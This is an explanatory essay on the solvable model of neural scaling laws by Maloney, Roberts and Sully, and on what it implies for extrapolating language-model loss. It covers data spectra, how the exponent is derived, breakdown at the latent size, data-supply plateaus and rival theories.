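# What Alexander Maloney's solvable scaling model implies for forecasting AI progress

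## How the model derives scaling laws from the spectrum of data

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates the error of a machine-learning system to the resources its developers put into it. The usual measure of error is the test loss, the system's average error on data it did not see in training. The usual resources are the size of the model, the quantity of training data and the amount of computation ("compute"). In most published laws the loss falls as a power of the resource. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, gives the basic form as

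L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where C is any one of the resources and A is a constant. The scaling exponent α sets how fast the loss falls, and L∞ is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scaling removes. Subtract L∞, take logarithms of both sides, and the curve becomes a straight line with slope −α.

The loss has fallen along that line for many orders of magnitude, but forecasters who extend it can't tell from past points where it will stop. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the power law as a "local empirical model", with no theorem behind it. Someone who knew what produces the power law might also be able to work out what would end it, and how far away that is. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) propose an explanation. They show, in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, how a power law in the statistics of the data leads to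 a power law in the loss. They don't forecast AI capabilities.

### The empirical laws

The line became famous in 2020, when Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that the loss of language models is a power law in model size, in dataset size and in compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Details of the architecture, such as the depth and width of the network, mattered little within a wide range. They also fitted a single formula to size and data together. With N for the number of parameters and T for the amount of data, it reads

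L(N, T) = [(n₀/N)^(p/q) + t₀/T]^q

where n₀, t₀, p and q are constants that come from the fit. When data are plentiful the second term vanishes and the loss falls as N^(−p). When the model is very large the first term vanishes and the loss falls as T^(−q). And if a developer enlarges the model while the dataset stays the same, the loss eventually stops falling, at a level that the dataset sets. That level is a bottleneck plateau.

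Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), from a team at DeepMind, revised the recipe. The team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained with the same compute on a quarter as much data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gives the team's fitted loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens (word fragments) and E is the irreducible loss.

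The exponents in language-model experiments tend to be small, so reducing the loss substantially takes a large increase in the resource being scaled. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times as much of that resource (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

Neither formula explains why the curve should be a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes one "popular suggestion", that the power law is already present in the dataset. A word's frequency, for example, is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law). Maloney and colleagues turned this suggestion into a calculation.

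The three are equal authors. In 2022 Maloney was at McGill University, Roberts at MIT and Salesforce, and Sully at the University of British Columbia and the AI company Anthropic. Maloney moved to Syracuse University in 2024 and was installed in a chair of quantum science there the following year, according to Syracuse University's *Kathy and Stan Walters Endowed Professor of Quantum Science Installed* (2025). Machine learning is a side interest for Maloney, who mainly studies quantum field theory, quantum gravity and the thermodynamics of black holes, according to the Aspen Center for Physics' *Meet Our Physicists*. The method reflects this background, using Feynman diagrams from particle physics to average over large random matrices.

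### The spectrum of natural data

The central statistic in the argument is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. For example, in a collection of photographs, the brightness of two neighbouring pixels might each have variance 1, with a covariance of 0.9 because neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. We can replace the two pixel values with their sum and difference, each divided by √2 to keep the scale. The sum has variance 1.9 and the difference has variance 0.1. The total is still 2, but 95% of it now lies in one direction, and the two new quantities are uncorrelated.

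The numbers 1.9 and 0.1 are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. It shows how much of the variation in a dataset a learner could account for by learning one independent direction, or ten, or a thousand.

Maloney and colleagues computed the spectra of two natural datasets. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 inputs per image. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, whose tokens the authors converted into vectors of 768 numbers with the embedding from the language model GPT-2. In both cases, from about the tenth eigenvalue onwards, the spectrum follows an approximate power law:

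λᵢ ∝ 1/i^(1+α)

The spectrum's power law ends in a steep drop at the number of samples or the number of inputs, whichever is smaller. Adding samples extends the power law. Maloney and his coauthors found that adding inputs does too, by keeping only some of the pixels or embedding components and then restoring more of them.

It is just as important that the spectra of CIFAR-10 and WikiText have no gap, or visible step between large eigenvalues and small ones. Statisticians often compress data by principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions with large eigenvalues and discards the others as noise. This works best when the spectrum has a gap. In these datasets, each further direction holds a little less variance than the one before, and no point in the spectrum separates signal from noise, so a learner can always do slightly better by learning one more direction. The spectrum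 need not follow an exact power law for this to hold. A log-normal process that resembles a power law over the relevant range would also suffice.

### Why nonlinear features matter

Larger networks and larger datasets keep improving performance well past the limits that the spectrum of the raw inputs would set. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 inputs per image, so its spectrum has at most 3,072 eigenvalues. If that spectrum alone determined performance, progress should stop once a model had learned 3,072 directions, and the other 47,000 or so images would add almost nothing.

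The length of the power law depends on the features, which are the functions of the input that a network computes and combines into its output. Maloney and colleagues mapped 15,000 CIFAR-10 images into larger feature spaces in two ways. A linear map added only zero eigenvalues, because weighted sums of the pixels can't produce more independent directions than the pixels had. When they then passed the sums through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the power law grew longer as they added features, until the number of images limited it. They summarize this as "power-law in, power-law out". The ReLU also lowered the exponent slightly, which in this theory makes the loss fall more slowly. With nonlinear features, once the number of features (N) and the number of training examples (T) both exceed the number of input dimensions, the smaller of the two sets the length of the power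 law.

N is the number of features in this model, but the number of parameters in the empirical laws. The two numbers match for very wide networks, because such a network behaves like a linear model with one feature per parameter. Each feature is the rate at which the output changes when its parameter changes. For the networks that companies train, this correspondence is only approximate.

### Building the model

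Nonlinear maps are hard to average over, so "A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws" uses a linear one. The model starts from a very large space of hidden variables and shrinks it linearly, rather than starting from a small input space and expanding it nonlinearly. The resulting spectrum has the form the derivation needs, a power law whose length depends on the smaller of N and T.

Each data point begins as M random numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ₁/i^(1+α), for i from 1 to M. M is the latent space size, the number of independent directions from which the data come, and it must be much larger than N and T. The label that the learner has to predict is a weighted sum of all M numbers, with weights drawn at random, so every direction affects the label, even those with the least variance. The authors include this condition to mimic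 language modelling, where there is always another regularity to learn.

The learner's only inputs are N features, each a random weighted sum of the M numbers, with weights that stay fixed. Training adjusts one final layer, which combines the features into a prediction. It uses ridge regression on T examples, choosing the coefficients that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. The ridge parameter γ sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression has an exact solution, so the result can be calculated without simulating a training run. The model therefore assumes that training has run to completion, and it covers only the trade-off between features and data, with no scaling law in compute.

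What remains is to compute the squared error on fresh examples and average it over every random ingredient. In the limit where γ goes to zero, and with N smaller than T, Maloney and colleagues find a test loss proportional to

Δ(N) / (1 − N/T)

with the roles of N and T exchanged when N is the larger. All the influence of the data sits in Δ. For n features, or n examples, the following equation defines it, with the sum running over all M directions:

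Σ λᵢ / (Δ + n·λᵢ) = 1

### Where the exponent comes from

A rough argument gives the exponent without that equation. Suppose n features or n examples let the learner capture the n largest directions and nothing else. The remaining error is the variance in all the other directions, which is the sum of 1/i^(1+α) over i > n. For large n, this sum is close to n^(−α)/α. With α = 1, it is 0.095 after ten directions, 0.00995 after a hundred and 0.0009995 after a thousand, so each tenfold increase in n cuts the error about tenfold. A spectrum that falls as 1/i^(1+α) therefore gives a loss that falls as 1/n^α, because the sum lowers the exponent by one.

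Random features are harder to analyze because each one mixes all the directions, but the equation for Δ helps. Multiplying both sides by n gives a sum of terms n·λᵢ/(Δ + n·λᵢ), each between 0 and 1, that equals n. Each term can be read as the fraction of direction i that the learner captures, which is nearly all of it when the eigenvalue is large and almost none when it is tiny. In total, the learner captures the equivalent of n directions. The uncaptured variance is the sum of each eigenvalue times its uncaptured fraction, and a line of algebra shows that this sum equals Δ. This agrees with the paper's interpretation of Δ as the part of the latent covariance that the learner misses because it has too few features or samples.

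For a power-law spectrum with n far below M, the solution is Δ = k·λ₁·n^(−α), where k depends only on α. At α = 1, k is (π/2)², or about 2.47, compared with 1 in the rough argument. Random features therefore leave about two and a half times as much variance uncaptured as the best n directions would, but the exponent is the same.

If the data have no structure, so that all M eigenvalues are equal (isotropic data), the equation for Δ gives an error proportional to M − n. Each additional tenth of the directions removes a tenth of the initial error, until none is left. On log-log axes, the curve is almost flat and then drops steeply, with no straight sloping section. An appendix gives the same result for a still simpler model.

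A power law in the data is not enough to produce both scaling laws either. The same appendix examines plain linear regression on power-law data, with no separate latent space. The loss then follows a power law in the number of examples but not in the number of features, because every feature added to the learner also enters the label and makes the task harder. To get both laws, the difficulty of the task has to be independent of the size of the learner. The model ensures this by generating labels from a separate latent space of size M.

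### Growing features and data together

With γ at zero the formula has a flaw. The factor 1/(1 − N/T) becomes infinite when N equals T, since a learner with exactly as many adjustable coefficients as examples fits every accident of its training set. A suitable ridge penalty removes the spike. Maloney and colleagues simulated the model with M = 6,000, tuned γ to its best value at each point, and found that a very simple formula fits the results when N and T are much smaller than M:

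L(N, T) = L₀·(1/N + 1/T)^α

This is the formula of Kaplan and colleagues with the two exponents equal and the two constants merged. It also contains the bottleneck plateau. Let α = 1 and start from N = T = 1,000, where the bracket equals 0.002. Ten times more data brings it to 0.0011, and a hundred times more to 0.00101. No quantity of data brings it below 0.001, so a developer who adds data alone can at best halve the loss. Raising N and T to 10,000 together brings the bracket to 0.0002, a tenth of where it started. As long as both stay far below M, the next tenfold step does the same again. (Near M the behaviour changes.)

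The mechanism that sets the exponent also explains why the number of examples and the number of features should grow together. Each additional example reveals roughly one more direction of the data, and the learner needs roughly one more feature to represent it. Adding more of one without the other is therefore wasteful.

The rule N = T fits Chinchilla's finding that model size and data should grow in equal proportion better than the original fit of Kaplan and colleagues, whose unequal exponents implied that model size should grow faster than data. This match is weaker evidence for the solvable model than it looks, because when the labels contain no noise, the model is exactly symmetric between features and examples and could not have produced unequal exponents, whatever is true of language models. Maloney and his coauthors warn that their result concerns linear models and may not carry over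 to networks that learn their own features. In practice, N = T corresponds only to a constant ratio of parameters to tokens, not to one parameter per token.

Maloney and his coauthors fitted the simple formula to simulations because they could solve the model exactly only when the ridge parameter γ was near zero. Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, solved it for any γ. The work later appeared in *Machine Learning: Science and Technology* (University of Utah, *A physicist tackles machine learning black box*, 2025). At the optimal γ, the loss roughly follows (1/N + 1/T)^α, with a correction factor that equals 1 when α = 1 and approaches 1 when N and T are far apart. The correction is modest elsewhere. At N = T, Zhang's expression puts the loss about 9% above the simple formula for α = 0.5 and about 28% below it for α = 2. Because the factor depends only on α and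 the ratio of N to T, it stays constant when N and T grow in proportion, so the loss still scales with exponent α.

Zhang also explained the symmetry between features and examples by showing that swapping their roles either leaves a diagram in the calculation unchanged or turns it into another one. Noise in the labels breaks the symmetry. Zhang expects that feature learning would generally break it too and give N and T different exponents. Real networks learn features and show slightly unequal exponents, so Zhang considers extending the model to include feature learning the essential next step.

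## Whether the derivation justifies extrapolating over many orders of magnitude

Suppose a forecaster has measured the loss of a family of models over a few orders of magnitude and wants to extend the line by another six. The derivation supports this only if three premises hold:

1. The spectrum of the data stays a power law far beyond the range in which anyone has measured it.
2. The network passes that power law on to the loss.
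3. Real training resembles training in the model, where the features never change and training always runs to completion.

The mathematics assumes all three, so the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

### How far the measured spectra reach

The measured power laws cover a short range. They start at the tenth eigenvalue and must end by the number of inputs, so they span at most 1.9 decades (factors of ten) in WikiText and 2.5 in CIFAR-10. The ReLU features that Maloney and colleagues computed from 15,000 images raise the CIFAR-10 maximum to 3.2 decades.

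Language models operate far outside this range. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the solvable model, each example reveals about one more direction, so if one token counts as one example, the power law would have to hold up to roughly the trillionth eigenvalue, nine orders of magnitude past the last one in the WikiText measurement. The tests in which Maloney and colleagues lengthened the power law are encouraging, but they all covered the same few orders of magnitude.

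A good fit inside the range is also weaker evidence than it looks. The theory tolerates log-normal spectra, which makes it easier to satisfy but makes extrapolation harder to justify, because such a spectrum can look straight over two decades while getting steadily steeper. If the slope changes by 0.03 per decade, it changes by about 0.06 over WikiText's 1.9 decades, which would be hard to see in a plot. Over nine more decades it changes by another 0.27, about as much as the entire data exponent in the original Chinchilla fit (0.28). In the solvable model, the loss would then fall faster than the straight line, because a steeper spectrum leaves less variance in the remaining directions.

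### From the spectrum to the loss

After a ReLU layer, α drops slightly, both in the model's synthetic data and in natural images. Maloney and colleagues conjecture that better architectures preserve the power law better, but they did not test this on transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

There is now a theorem about part of this step. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, studied Gaussian data that pass through random weights and then a polynomial of degree p, which takes the place of the ReLU. If the data's eigenvalues fall as 1/j^(1+α), they proved that nearly all the eigenvalues of the features are of order

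(log^(p−1)(j+1) / j)^(1+α)

The logarithm grows too slowly to change the exponent in the limit, so the features inherit α exactly. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, but numerical experiments suggest it behaves similarly.

However, a spectrum measured over a finite range can be far from this limit. Paquette and colleagues took data whose spectrum has slope 1.31, applied quadratic and cubic activations, and fitted the resulting spectra between the 11th and 200th eigenvalues. The fitted slopes were between 1.06 and 1.17. The scaling exponent α is the slope minus one, so a modest error in the slope becomes a large relative error in α. Estimating α from these fits would give a value between 0.06 and 0.17, when the true value is 0.31.

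They also passed CIFAR-10 images through several real architectures. Every layer stayed close to a power law, but the slope changed. It was 1.35 for the images themselves and ranged from 1.13 to 1.34 across the layers of an untrained ResNet-20 (a standard image-recognition network). After training, the last layers of three different networks had slopes from 1.40 to 1.53. So the power-law form looks robust, but the slope depends on the architecture and on training.

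A longer spectrum doesn't guarantee a longer scaling law, as an experiment by Maloney and colleagues shows. They compared synthetic data from their own model, cut down to 784 inputs, with the handwritten 7s and 9s in MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel digit images. They passed both datasets through a random ReLU layer with 20,000 features, then trained a linear model to predict the labels. The ReLU layer extended the spectrum past 784 for both datasets. On the synthetic data, the loss stopped falling once there were more than 784 training examples, but on MNIST it kept falling until all 12,214 training images were in use, 1.2 orders of magnitude further.

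Maloney and his coauthors argue that cutting the synthetic data down to 784 inputs destroyed information that the labels depended on. The ReLU then created new directions with the right eigenvalues, but these had no reason to line up with the lost ones. Natural images seem to keep enough information in their pixels for a nonlinear layer to recover something useful, so extrapolation works better on real data than on the model's data. But the eigenvalues don't explain why the MNIST curve continued, and the theory can't predict how long new features will remain useful.

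The labels also matter because their weights are random in the solvable model, so the part of the label that depends on a direction shrinks at the same rate as that direction's variance. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, let the two rates differ. The variance of direction k falls as k^(−b) and its contribution to the label as k^(−a). Except on very easy tasks, the loss then falls with data and with model size at exponent a − 1, regardless of b. They measured both rates for an image network trained to tell animate from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M, a much larger version of CIFAR-10. The spectrum gave b = 2.0, which would imply a scaling exponent of 1 if the labels were random. The measured label contributions gave a − 1 = 0.15, so an estimate based only on the spectrum would have been almost seven times too high.

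### Training time and learned features

Forecasters usually extend the curve of loss against training compute, which the solvable model lacks. Bordelon and colleagues derived one by following gradient descent, the usual training procedure, over time. Gradient descent learns directions with large variance first and needs a time proportional to k^b to reach direction k. After t steps it has learned about t^(1/b) directions, and the loss has fallen as t^(−(a−1)/b). Compute is proportional to model size times training steps, and dividing it optimally between the two gives

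L ∝ C^(−(a−1)/(1+b))

For the random labels of Maloney's model, a and b both equal 1 + α, and the compute exponent is α/(2 + α). With α = 1, the loss falls with exponent 1 in data or features, 1/2 in training time and 1/3 in compute. The exponent from the 2022 derivation is therefore the wrong one for a compute curve, even if the rest of the derivation carries over.

On CIFAR-5M the formula gives an exponent of 0.15/3.0 = 0.05. Linearised networks, which keep their initial features throughout training, closely matched this. Ordinary networks, which learn their features, had substantially different exponents and performed better.

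Maloney and colleagues suspect that feature learning isn't essential to scaling laws, since their model produces both the power law and the plateau without it. They may be right that a power law would exist anyway. A forecaster also needs its exponent, and there feature learning matters. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a model in which training can reweight the initial features. Let r be the exponent for training time when the features stay fixed. If r is above 1, which they call an easy task, feature learning lowers the loss but leaves the exponent alone. If r is below 1, a hard task, the exponent rises to

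2r / (1 + r)

which is nearly double when r is small. With random labels r is α/(1 + α), which is always below 1, so every task in Maloney's model counts as hard. Most tasks with real data seem to be hard as well. The exponent for model size doesn't change, because training in this model can only recombine the features that the network started with.

Putting the CIFAR-5M measurements into the new formula raises the compute exponent from 0.05 to about 0.07. The theory predicted the time exponent well in experiments on an enlarged version of MNIST. On CIFAR-5M, the loss followed the prediction at first but then fell faster than even the improved theory predicted. The theory also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, whereas developers train most modern models with cross-entropy loss and adaptive optimisers. The third premise is therefore false as stated for frontier language models,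 and nobody has yet worked out how much this matters.

### Other explanations of the same curve

A power law in the loss can arise without a power law in the data, so the one that Kaplan and colleagues observed over seven orders of magnitude doesn't establish that the spectrum continues. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* demonstrates this with small transformers trained to predict random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges. Neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss followed one, with an exponent of about 1.03 in model size and 0.75 in data. Power laws fitted the results much better than exponentials did. The spectrum may still drive the curve for language, but we can't infer that from the curve.

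A forecaster's concerns should depend on which explanation is right. Sharma and Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the data lie on a surface of low dimension d in the input space. Adding examples brings neighbouring points closer together, with spacing proportional to T^(−1/d), so the network interpolates between them more accurately. The scaling exponent is then inversely proportional to d, and the power law continues as long as the surface has the same dimension at finer scales. Maloney and colleagues measured the spacing in their synthetic data and found that it depended on α in the way this theory suggests, but not on the latent space size M. Measuring d would therefore give the scaling exponent but not the point at which the power law ends.

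Superposition is a more recent candidate. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their vectors overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a toy network to reconstruct 10,240 features through a much narrower layer, and varied how often each feature occurred. When they discouraged overlap, the network learned the most common features and ignored the rest. The loss was then the total frequency of the ignored features, so it followed a power law only if the frequencies did. This is the same sum over a tail as in the solvable model, and it depends on the tail's shape in the same way.

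When they encouraged overlap, the network represented every feature and the loss came from interference. If many vectors share m dimensions, their squared overlaps are typically about 1/m, and the loss fell as 1/m whether feature frequencies declined exponentially, linearly or as a power law, but very steep power laws gave larger exponents. Four families of open language models showed strong superposition and an exponent near 1. On this account, changing the tail of the data would have little effect on how loss scales with width, as long as features still greatly outnumber dimensions.

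Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that generic mechanisms fix all the exponents of current language models. The softmax, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, gives an exponent of 1/3 in training time, which carries over to data. Superposition and the averaging of errors across layers together give 1/3 in model size. The compute exponent is then 1/6. On their account, changing the dataset would alter the coefficients but not the exponents, which is nearly the opposite of what Maloney and colleagues concluded.

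The theory fits the published losses of three model families (Chinchilla, Pythia and Farseer) well, but the main fits fix the exponents at their theoretical values and adjust only the coefficients. They are therefore better evidence that the data allow an exponent of 1/3 than that the data require it. Liu and Gore report that fits with free exponents also work well, and they say the hypothesis is plausible but still needs verification. If it is confirmed, it gives forecasters a better reason to extrapolate than the solvable model does, because it doesn't rely on trillions of unmeasured eigenvalues.

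### Predicting the exponent from text

A stronger test would be to calculate an exponent from the data and then see whether trained models match it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did this for the exponent in training data. Their mechanism is about context. To use a word n tokens back, a model needs enough data to distinguish the correlation at that distance from sampling noise. The correlation falls as n^(−β) and the noise as P^(−1/2), where P is the number of training tokens, so the usable context grows as P^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ) when the context gets longer. Combining the two gives

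α = γ / (2β)

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which predict an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, they measured γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which predict 0.141 ± 0.025. They then trained transformers on different amounts of each dataset. The exponents they measured were consistent with the predictions when they fitted up to 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and all 8 points on WikiText.

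This is the best evidence so far that statistics of text can set a language model's exponent. The prediction still relies partly on trained models, because there are too many possible contexts to count and Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from the models' losses. They did find similar values across different architectures. The result gives little support to the solvable model in particular, because they assume that a network quickly learns to use everything within its usable context, and they expect models with fixed features to fail at this.

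The WikiText measurement also gives reason for caution about extrapolation, because its correlations follow a broken power law, with one slope up to about 32 tokens and another beyond. The team used the first slope because the usable context in their experiments was only a few tens of tokens. Their formula implies that the exponent should change once the context grows past the break. With β = 0.94, a tenfold longer context takes only about 76 times more data. They leave open whether the theory holds for trillions of tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

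### What a small error in the exponent costs

Small differences between exponents matter a great deal when extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. With α = 0.05, a millionfold increase in the resource leaves 50% of the reducible loss, compared with 44% at α = 0.06. The difference is larger when forecasters estimate how much of the resource it would take to reach a given loss, as they often do. Halving the reducible loss takes about a millionfold increase at α = 0.05 and about a 100,000-fold increase at α = 0.06, so an error of 0.01 in the exponent produces a tenfold error in the estimate of the resource needed.

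Current estimates of the exponent differ by much more than 0.01. The table lists exponents for training data in language models, and the last column shows how much loss would remain under each after a millionfold increase in data.

| Source | Basis | Exponent | Reducible loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and colleagues | Statistics of WikiText | 0.141 | 14% |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | Statistics of TinyStories | 0.185 | 8% |
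| Liu and Gore | Original Chinchilla fit, quoted for comparison | 0.28 | 2% |
| Liu and Gore | Softmax theory | 1/3 | 1% |
| Liu and Gore | Replication of the Chinchilla fit, quoted for comparison | 0.37 | 0.6% |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | Two-layer transformers trained on web text | about 0.5 | 0.1% |

Some of this spread is real, since the datasets differ, but some probably comes from the fitting. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* shows that leaving out the irreducible loss can make an exponent look less than half its true size. The Chinchilla fits include an irreducible term, while Cagnetta and colleagues appear to read their slopes directly from the loss. Each estimate also has its own uncertainty. The WikiText prediction has an error bar of 0.025 either way, so the reducible loss remaining after six orders of magnitude of scaling could be anywhere from 10% to 20%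 of its starting value.

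## How the power law ends when data structure or data supply runs out

In the solvable model, the power law can end in two ways. In a breakdown, the number of features or examples exceeds the latent space size M, and the learner exhausts the structure in the data. In a bottleneck plateau, developers run out of examples while plenty of structure remains. Forecasters need to distinguish the two because the loss drops or changes slope at a breakdown but stalls at a plateau.

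### Breakdown at M

The simple formula L₀·(1/N + 1/T)^α holds only far below M. In simulations with M = 6,000, Maloney and colleagues saw the loss fall below it as N approached M, and found that a corrected law fits much better:

L(N, T) = L₀·[(1/N + 1/T)^α − M^(−α)]

The subtraction takes off the variance that the simple formula counts beyond direction M, where there is none.

If α = 1 and N = T = n, the bracket is 2/n − 1/M, compared with 2/n in the uncorrected law. The table shows how much the uncorrected law overstates the loss, as a share of its own prediction, for this case and for a smaller exponent closer to those of language models.

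| N = T | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| M/1,000,000 | 0.00005% | 23% |
| M/100 | 0.5% | 59% |
| M/10 | 5% | 74% |
| M | 50% | 93% |

With α = 1, the correction hardly matters until N and T are within a factor of ten of M. With α = 0.1, the distant directions hold so much of the variance that M matters even when it is a million times larger than N and T.

The formula can't be right in the last row, which is at the edge of its range. A learner with M features and M noiseless examples has M equations in M unknowns, so it can recover the label exactly. Once N and T both exceed M, the loss is zero. If N already exceeds M and T approaches M from below, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1 − T/M, which appears as a steep drop on log-log axes.

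Noise in the training labels removes the cliff. Past M there are no new directions to learn, but the learner's coefficients still contain error from the noisy labels, and more examples average that error out. The loss, measured against the true labels, then falls as 1/T regardless of α.

The breakdown of the power law would speed up improvement if α is below 1, as it is for language models, and slow it down if α is above 1. With α = 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times as many features and examples before M, but only about twice as many examples well past M.

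The 1/T result assumes that the noise in each example is independent of the noise in the others. Maloney and colleagues say it isn't obvious that this assumption suits models that learn by predicting their own data, as language models do. If thousands of web pages copy the same error, for instance, collecting more pages won't average it out.

### M is not the intrinsic dimension

M can be larger than every other number in the problem even if natural data lie on a surface of low dimension, because M is not the dimension of that surface. That dimension, called the intrinsic dimension, was about 12 for data with α = 1 in the simulations of Maloney and colleagues, whatever the value of M.

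M counts every direction that has any variance, but the distance between two points depends mainly on the few directions with the most variance. With α = 1, raising M from a thousand to a million adds only about 0.06% to the total variance. The distances between points therefore barely change, even though the power law extends a thousand times further.

### Why a loss curve can't reveal M

Maloney and colleagues asked experimenters to measure M for language, and suggested fitting the corrected law to larger models. In their own simulations this would work, because the loss there has no irreducible part. Language does have one. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out, a language model's loss equals the entropy of the next token given its context (the unpredictability that remains for a perfect predictor) plus a term for the model's own errors. Adding this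 entropy, E, to the corrected law and regrouping gives

L(N, T) = [E − L₀·M^(−α)] + L₀·(1/N + 1/T)^α

M now appears only inside the constant. A fit gives one value for that constant, but infinitely many pairs of E and M produce the same value, so training more models below M doesn't help determine E or M.

The cancellation is exact for the corrected law, which is itself a fit. The paper's approximate solution without a ridge penalty has one more term, which varies with T/M, so a constant can't absorb it. With α = 0.1 and unlimited features, this term is about 0.1% of the loss at T = M/100 and 2% at T = M/10. An experimenter would notice it only when T is almost at M.

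The correction hardly matters for forecasting the loss below M, because a fit with a free constant has already absorbed it. But if M is finite, the fitted constant is lower than the true irreducible loss, and the fitted curve approaches a level that no model can reach. In their 2022 paper, Maloney and colleagues took the success of Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which has no constant, as a hint that language models were not yet affected by finite M. That success could equally mean that E and L₀·M^(−α) roughly cancel.

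An independent measurement of E would resolve the ambiguity, but it would need to be very accurate. M is proportional to the gap between E and the fitted constant, raised to the power −1/α. If α = 0.1, overestimating the gap by 10% makes the estimate of M 2.6 times too small. Linguists and information theorists have tried to measure the entropy of text directly, but their estimates converge extremely slowly as the context grows, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026).

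Even the fitted constant, the irreducible loss, is poorly known. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted several formulas to the same 20 training runs, whose losses were around 3. The Chinchilla formula put the irreducible loss at 2.11. Two formulas that fitted better put it at 0.31 and 0.23, and both estimates fell to practically zero when the team left out the five runs with the most data. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) likewise reports a substantial irreducible loss from one fitted law and a value near zero from another.

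Fits to much stronger models have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates the losses of public models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for contexts of 512 bytes. That is 7% below the 0.638 scored by Kimi-K2-Base, the best model under those settings. The real gap could be larger, because extrapolating loss curves can't separate E from E − L₀·M^(−α).

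Nobody appears to have measured M for language since 2022. The closest work concerns related quantities. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) fits power laws to the activations inside language models, but those spectra end at the width of the layer, which the designer chose. *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (2026) derives the spectrum expected from data with a given exponent and relative latent size. This could help someone estimate M from a spectrum instead of a loss curve, though they would still have to measure trillions of eigenvalues. Otherwise, Maloney and colleagues propose looking for a change of slope at a scale where nothing else explains it, but that change would appear only after the power law had begun to break down.

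### The cost of running out of text

A fixed data supply limits how much a larger model can reduce loss. Suppose the scaling exponent α is 0.1, and the model size N and dataset size T are equal and far below M, the size of the data's latent space. If developers enlarge the model without limit but keep the same data, 1/N + 1/T falls by at most half, so the reducible loss falls by at most 6.7%. If they increase both N and T tenfold, the reducible loss falls by 20.6%.

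The 6.7% figure depends heavily on the formula. The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for model size and data, which are equal at the optimum if their exponents match. An infinitely large model would then remove half of the reducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* derives a law in which only the larger of the two terms counts, so enlarging the model alone would not reduce the loss.

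Experiments by Xu and colleagues support something close to the solvable model. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. The Chinchilla formula predicts that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size, but in their runs larger models gained more. They proposed a formula in which model size and data interact, as they do in the solvable model. When they fitted it to the smaller datasets and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens, its typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula. With their fitted constants, if the model-size and data terms are equal, making the model infinitely large would cut the reducible loss by about 12%.

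How soon this matters depends on how much text exists. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates the stock of public human-written text good enough for training at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. The 2024 revision of the paper behind it (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that training sets would reach the size of the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or slightly earlier if developers trained models on more data than is optimal for their size. No newer estimate of the stock seems to have replaced this one, and papers from 2026 still cite it.

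The interval for the stock spans a factor of ten. At α = 0.1, moving from the low end to the high end lowers reducible loss by the same 20.6%. The interval's width matters less for the date the stock runs out, because demand grows much faster than supply. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites annual growth of 1.03 times for web text and 4 times for pretraining compute. Over five years, that is 16% more text and about a thousand times more compute.

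### Repeating the same text

In the solvable model, a second copy of an example adds nothing, because T counts distinct examples and training always runs to completion. Developers who train on their text only once (one epoch) stop well before completion, so repeating the text can teach the model some of what it missed the first time. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text for up to four epochs was almost as good as using fresh text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) still uses this result as its starting point.

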